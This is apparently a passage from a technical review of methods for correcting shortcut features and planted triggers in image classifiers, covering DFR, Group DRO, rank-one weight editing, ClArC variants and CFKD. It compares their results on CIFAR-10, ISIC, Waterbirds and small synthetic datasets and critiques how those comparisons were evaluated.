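Deep Feature Reweighting (DFR) retrains only the network's last layer, using the same number of images from each group. It assumes that the earlier layers have already learned the core features and that the last layer merely gives the artifact too much weight. The smallest group limits the size of the balanced set, so if there are four groups and the smallest has eight images, the set has only 32.

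Group distributionally robust optimisation (Group DRO) changes every layer and uses all the training images. In place of the average loss, it minimises the loss of the worst group:

$$\min_\theta \max_g \; \mathbb{E}\big[\ell(\theta; x, y) \mid (x, y) \in g\big],$$

where $\theta$ is the network's weights, $\ell$ is the loss on one image and $g$ is a group. In practice, every group contributes to each update, but groups with a history of high loss count for more. The method can also add $C/\sqrt{n_g}$ to the loss of a group with $n_g$ images, where $C$ is a constant. This adds $0.35C$ for a group of eight images and only $0.05C$ for one of 392, because networks usually generalise worse from small groups. A large network can simply memorise eight images, so Group DRO also needs strong regularisation, meaning a penalty on large weights or an early end to training.

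Neither method can correct the mountain-bike border on the original ImageNet data if no other class has such a border, because the group of bordered images from other classes is empty. A developer could fill that group by pasting borders onto those classes' images, but this is most of what augmentative ClArC already does.

### Editing a layer with one cleaned image

*Attribution-Guided Model Rectification of Unreliable Neural Network Behaviors* (Yang, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) corrects a network by directly editing the weights of one or more layers. The method needs only one image with the artifact and a cleaned copy of it.

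A layer multiplies its input, called the key $k$, by a weight matrix $W$ to produce an output, the value. Let $k^*$ be the key from the image with the artifact and $v^*$ the value from the cleaned copy. The edit makes the layer respond to $k^*$ with $v^*$:

$$W' = W + \Lambda\,(C^{-1}k^*)^\top, \qquad \Lambda = \frac{v^* - Wk^*}{k^{*\top}C^{-1}k^*}.$$

The matrix $C$ summarises the keys the layer receives during training. The formula for $\Lambda$ is the exact solution for a single key. The change is called a rank-one edit because it is a column of numbers multiplied by a row.

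The factor $C^{-1}$ reduces the edit's effect on ordinary images. Suppose keys have two numbers, the first typically around 10 in size and the second around 1, and $C$ is diagonal with entries 100 and 1. If $k^* = (5, 5)$, then $C^{-1}k^* = (0.05, 5)$. The dot product of this vector with $k^*$ is 25.25, but with an ordinary key of $(10, 0)$ it is only 0.5. The edit therefore changes the layer's response to the ordinary key about 2% as much as its response to $k^*$. Projecting out the direction of $k^*$ would change both responses equally.

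Projective ClArC is also a rank-one change to the next layer's weights, apart from a constant term. It uses the same direction to detect the artifact and to determine what to remove. The edit can use a different direction for each, and the best directions often differ.

Yang and colleagues automatically choose which layer to edit. They calculate how much each layer's activations contribute to the difference in output between the marked and cleaned images, and estimate how much editing that layer would reduce the difference. They repeat this after each edit until the difference is small enough or overall accuracy has fallen by a set amount. They chose the best layer this way in 80% of the ResNet-18 and ResNet-34 networks they tested, and in one of two EfficientNet-B4 networks.

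### The same logo as a trigger and as an artifact

Yang and colleagues tested the edit on planted triggers and on patterns that behave like natural artifacts. They created both by blending the same half-transparent Firefox logo into training images. For the trigger task on CIFAR-10, they added the logo to 1% of the training images, all from outside the first class, and relabeled them as that class. For the pattern task, they added it to half of the first class's images and left the labels correct. They also ran the competing methods themselves.

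Attack success is the share of images with the trigger that the network assigns to the target class. The last two columns give accuracy on the affected class in the pattern task. All figures are percentages for CIFAR-10.

| Correction | Cleaned images used | Trigger: overall accuracy | Trigger: attack success | Pattern: overall accuracy | Class without logo | Class with logo |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
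| None | – | 93.67 | 99.94 | 94.00 | 94.42 | 100.00 |
| Fine-tuning | 20 | 91.58 | 13.22 | 93.47 | 88.97 | 99.62 |
| Projective ClArC | 20 | 89.97 | 6.21 | 88.29 | 16.89 | 17.12 |
| Augmentative ClArC | 20 | 92.53 | 6.32 | 92.41 | 76.77 | 79.34 |
| Edit, final layer only | 1 | 92.93 | 2.57 | 93.19 | 96.65 | 98.88 |
| Edit, layer chosen | 1 | 93.65 | 1.34 | 92.93 | 94.29 | 96.15 |
| Edit, layer chosen | 20 | 93.61 | 0.26 | 93.99 | 94.30 | 94.42 |

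The edit used one cleaned image and reduced attack success from 99.94% to 1.34%, with almost no loss of accuracy. In a network trained with the trigger in several positions, an edit based on a logo in the bottom right corner also reduced attack success in the other positions tested, from over 99% to below 10%.

Projective ClArC handled the trigger fairly well but failed badly on the pattern task, where accuracy on the affected class fell from 94.42% to 16.89%. It also fell on ImageNet, from 81.25% to 8.32%. Yang and colleagues do not explain either drop.

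The CIFAR-10 figures suggest that the damage was confined to the affected class, which the network had largely stopped recognising. That class makes up a tenth of the test images, so a loss of 77.5 points there should lower overall accuracy by about 7.8 points. Overall accuracy fell by only 5.7 points, so accuracy on the other nine classes apparently did not fall.

A direction that mixes the logo with the class's own core features would have this effect. In the pattern task, every training image with a logo also shows the right kind of object, so both are evidence for the same label. The network may respond to the two in overlapping ways, and a direction estimated from 20 images could easily include part of the object. In the trigger task, the logo has to outweigh the evidence from a frog or a truck, so the network should respond to it more strongly and distinctly, as Anders and colleagues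 argued when they compared a patch on relabelled and correctly labelled images.

Part of the contrast may come from the measurements. Attack success would be zero for a network that never predicted the target class. Projection lowered overall accuracy in the trigger task by 3.7 points, which could reflect a loss of up to 37 points in the target class. Measuring accuracy on that class would show whether projection had done similar damage there.

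The baselines could also have been weaker than necessary. Delzer and Bender improved all nine of their networks with projection followed by further training, and they found that the choice of layer mattered more than any other setting. On Waterbirds, a dataset of birds on land and water backgrounds, Yang and colleagues report that Group DRO raised accuracy in the worst group only from 62.90% to 63.60%, while their edit reached 69.18%. The original Group DRO paper had reported a significant improvement on the same dataset. The drop to 16.89% therefore shows that projection can fail badly on correctly labelled artifacts, but it's weak evidence about how often this happens.

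Another weakness of the pattern task is that the logo appears only on test images of its own class. The uncorrected network already classified 94% of these correctly, so correction could add at most 5.6 points. The test does not show how many images of frogs or trucks the network would misclassify as the first class if the logo were added to them. An insertion test would reveal this error, which is the more serious one.

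### Coloured patches on skin photographs

Yang and colleagues also tested a natural artifact, the coloured patches that appear next to some benign lesions in the ISIC collection. They made cleaned copies of ten photographs by covering the patches with skin from elsewhere in the same photograph. They then used an EfficientNet-B4 to classify lesions as benign or malignant.

Before the edit, the network's accuracy was 87.5% on images with patches and 61.5% on images without them, a difference of 26 points. Afterwards the difference was 1.5 points, because accuracy fell to 62.5% on images with patches and stayed about the same, at 61.0%, on the others. A successful correction should have this effect if the network had been relying on the patches to get the right answer, but the edit did not make the network better at judging lesions.

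The difference between the two accuracies isn't enough on its own to rank corrections. On CIFAR-10, projective ClArC reduced it to 0.23 points, a smaller difference than the edit left with one cleaned image, but it did so by misclassifying nearly every image in the class. On ISIC, augmentative ClArC reduced it to 5 points, but accuracy on the images without patches fell from 61.5% to 54.5%.

A low attack success rate can be misleading too. In *Rethinking Backdoor Adversarial Unlearning through the Lens of Catastrophic Forgetting*, Zhu, Wei and colleagues (2026) took networks that three leading defences had cleaned of planted triggers and briefly fine-tuned them on data that included a few planted images. Attack success rose above 80% in most cases, while networks that had never had a backdoor resisted the same treatment. The cleaned networks must have kept some trace of the trigger. It is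 unknown whether reliance on natural artifacts returns as easily, but developers often fine-tune networks on new photographs, which may well contain the same border or watermark.

### A comparison on small datasets

Delzer and Bender compared five corrections on the datasets they had used to test SpRAy. Except for the follicle images, each training set had 800 images, with only eight in any group that contradicted the shortcut. The validation set, used to choose settings, had 200 images, with two in each of these small groups. The test sets were much larger. All the networks were ResNet-18s trained from random weights.

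The table gives test accuracy averaged over the four groups, in per cent. In each pair, the first figure comes from true group labels and the second from labels inferred with SpRAy. A single figure means SpRAy gave no usable labels. CFKD does not need group labels.

| Dataset | No correction | CFKD | RR-ClArC | Projective ClArC | Group DRO | DFR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squares, symmetric | 51.1 | 94.5 | 79.6 / 86.8 | 78.6 / 76.1 | 61.3 / 64.2 | 52.1 / 52.1 |
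| Squares, asymmetric | 68.1 | 91.5 | 92.4 / 90.4 | 85.2 / 76.2 | 77.1 / 76.8 | 73.9 / 68.8 |
| Smiling, symmetric | 51.3 | 79.6 | 68.7 / 57.0 | 65.9 / 64.6 | 56.3 / 59.6 | 57.5 / 54.0 |
| Smiling, asymmetric | 59.4 | 86.6 | 80.5 | 65.6 | 64.0 | 58.2 |
| Blond, symmetric | 72.7 | 79.1 | 74.5 | 74.4 | 73.0 | 73.1 |
| Blond, asymmetric | 76.2 | 87.2 | 78.6 | 77.1 | 77.2 | 76.9 |
| Cancer, symmetric | 55.3 | 78.7 | 81.3 | 72.1 | 72.6 | 63.2 |
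| Cancer, asymmetric | 75.4 | 75.4 | 75.1 / 75.8 | 81.5 / 76.5 | 81.0 / 77.0 | 81.8 / 77.5 |
| Follicles | 72.5 | 83.9 | 79.8 / 68.8 | 76.6 / 78.3 | 79.2 / 73.5 | 82.7 / 76.1 |

With true labels, the average gain over the nine rows was 4.2 points for DFR, 6.6 for Group DRO, 10.6 for projective ClArC, 14.3 for RR-ClArC and 19.4 for CFKD. On the five datasets that also had inferred labels, DFR's average gain fell from 5.9 points with true labels to 2.0 with inferred ones, and RR-ClArC's fell from 15.4 to 12.1.

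CFKD came first in six rows and second in two. It creates new images for the small groups, whereas DFR and Group DRO can only give more weight to the eight images that exist. Unlike the ClArC methods, it also does not have to estimate an artifact's direction from those eight images. This probably helps most with a complicated feature like gender, and CFKD was the only method that clearly improved the "blond" classifiers.

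It failed only on the asymmetric cancer images, where average accuracy did not change but worst-group accuracy fell from 42.1% to 36.2%. Group DRO raised worst-group accuracy to 75.6%. Delzer and Bender could not find out why it failed, because only a pathologist can judge whether an altered picture of tissue is realistic or what its label should be.

Unlike the other methods, CFKD had help from a teacher, a network trained on balanced data that stood in for a human expert. A human teacher would have to judge four counterfactuals for each of 1,000 images, making 4,000 judgements, compared with 1,000 for someone labelling every image by hand for the artifact. The expert wouldn't need to know about the artifact in advance, which may justify the extra work. CFKD also needed the most computation, while projective ClArC usually finished training in one or two minutes.

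The comparison is not an independent test of CFKD, because Bender developed the method and Delzer is a co-author of the 2025 paper on it. The five CFKD scores in that paper reappear unchanged in the comparison, but some of the competing methods' scores differ. DFR's score on the follicle images rose from 73.3% in the 2025 paper to 82.7% in the comparison, which reduced CFKD's lead over the next best method from 4.1 points to 1.2.

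DFR and Group DRO may also do better under other conditions. DFR works best with images that the network has not seen, but Delzer and Bender had none to spare and reused training images. In most cases the network already classified all 32 of these images correctly, so the loss was close to zero and the last layer barely changed. For the follicles, they used 372 images, of which the network initially classified 81.6% correctly, and the result was one of DFR's best. Developers normally use Group DRO from the start of training, but Delzer and Bender used it to correct a network that was already trained.

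### Choosing settings with two validation images

Every correction has settings, such as the layer or the strength of a penalty. Researchers usually try many settings and keep the ones that do best on validation images. Delzer and Bender had only two validation images for each of the small groups. Accuracy in such a group can only be 0%, 50% or 100%, so one image in it changes the average over four groups by 12.5 points.

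A poor correction can therefore look perfect in validation. If a network classifies only 30% of a small group correctly, it still has a 9% chance of getting both validation images right. In a search over 50 settings that all produce such networks, we would expect four or five to get both right by luck, if the results were independent. These would rank above a good network that happened to miss one image.

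This hurt RR-ClArC most, because it has many settings and small changes to them can alter the result drastically. Delzer and Bender tried penalty strengths from 0.1 to 10 million. For smiling faces with inferred labels, the network they selected scored 57.0%. Another candidate, ranked twelfth on the validation images, would have come close to the 68.7% achieved with true labels. The inferred labels were good enough to correct the network but not to choose the best candidate. For the follicles, a candidate's validation score barely predicted its test score.

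Group DRO and DFR have few settings, so their results are less likely to be lucky. CFKD avoids lucky results by measuring how often the teacher accepts the network's counterfactuals as real changes of class, a measure that does not depend on the rare validation images.

Corrections for borders and watermarks are easier to evaluate, because a developer can easily paste copies of the artifact onto other images. Adding the border to a few hundred validation images from other classes would give a much more reliable score than two natural examples. This isn't possible for gender or follicle size.

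### Several shortcuts at once

Most of these experiments involve a single known artifact, but the ImageNet class "mountain bike" has at least two spurious features, the grey border and the forest. Correcting for the border could make a classifier rely more on the forest. Li, Evtimov and colleagues, who measured the effect of Chinese watermarks on ImageNet classifiers, conclude in *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma* that shortcuts come in multiples and that reducing reliance on one can increase reliance on others.

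Gradient starvation may be one reason. While the border lets the network classify an image by a large margin, training on that image barely changes the network's other weights. If a correction removes the border's influence and training continues, the loss on that image rises and the network starts learning from it again. It may learn more about the bicycle, or it may rely on the forest, which also lowers the loss and may be easier to use.

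Corrections without further training can't add to what the network has learned, but they can change each remaining feature's share of the score. Suppose the bicycle adds 6 points to a score, the border 3 and the forest 1. Removing the border's contribution raises the forest's share from 10% to 14%, even though the forest still adds 1 point.

Removing several artifacts together causes other difficulties. When Bareeva and colleagues projected out ten directions, the networks they tested fell to chance performance. For methods that use group labels, each additional artifact doubles the number of groups, so two classes and three artifacts make 16, and the rarest groups soon have no images. If 2% of a class's 400 training images contradict one shortcut and 2% contradict another, and the two are independent, the expected number of images that contradict both is 0.16.

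CFKD should in principle cope better with several artifacts, because it can make several counterfactuals for each image and change a different feature in each. Bender and colleagues state that it scales to several artifacts, but they report no experiment with more than one planted shortcut. They report that CFKD improved networks trained on data without the planted correlation, and infer that it had corrected other, unknown shortcuts. The extra images and the teacher's knowledge of the task could also explain the improvement.

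Delzer and Bender could not measure whether any correction had made the networks rely more on other shortcuts. Their datasets probably contained some, since SpRAy had also picked out black bars on the tissue images and background colours behind the faces, but these features were unlabelled.

Spurious ImageNet already includes the test images needed for mountain bikes, which are photographs of woodland without a bicycle. Counting how many of them a network labels "mountain bike" before and after its response to the border is corrected would show whether it had come to rely more on the forest.
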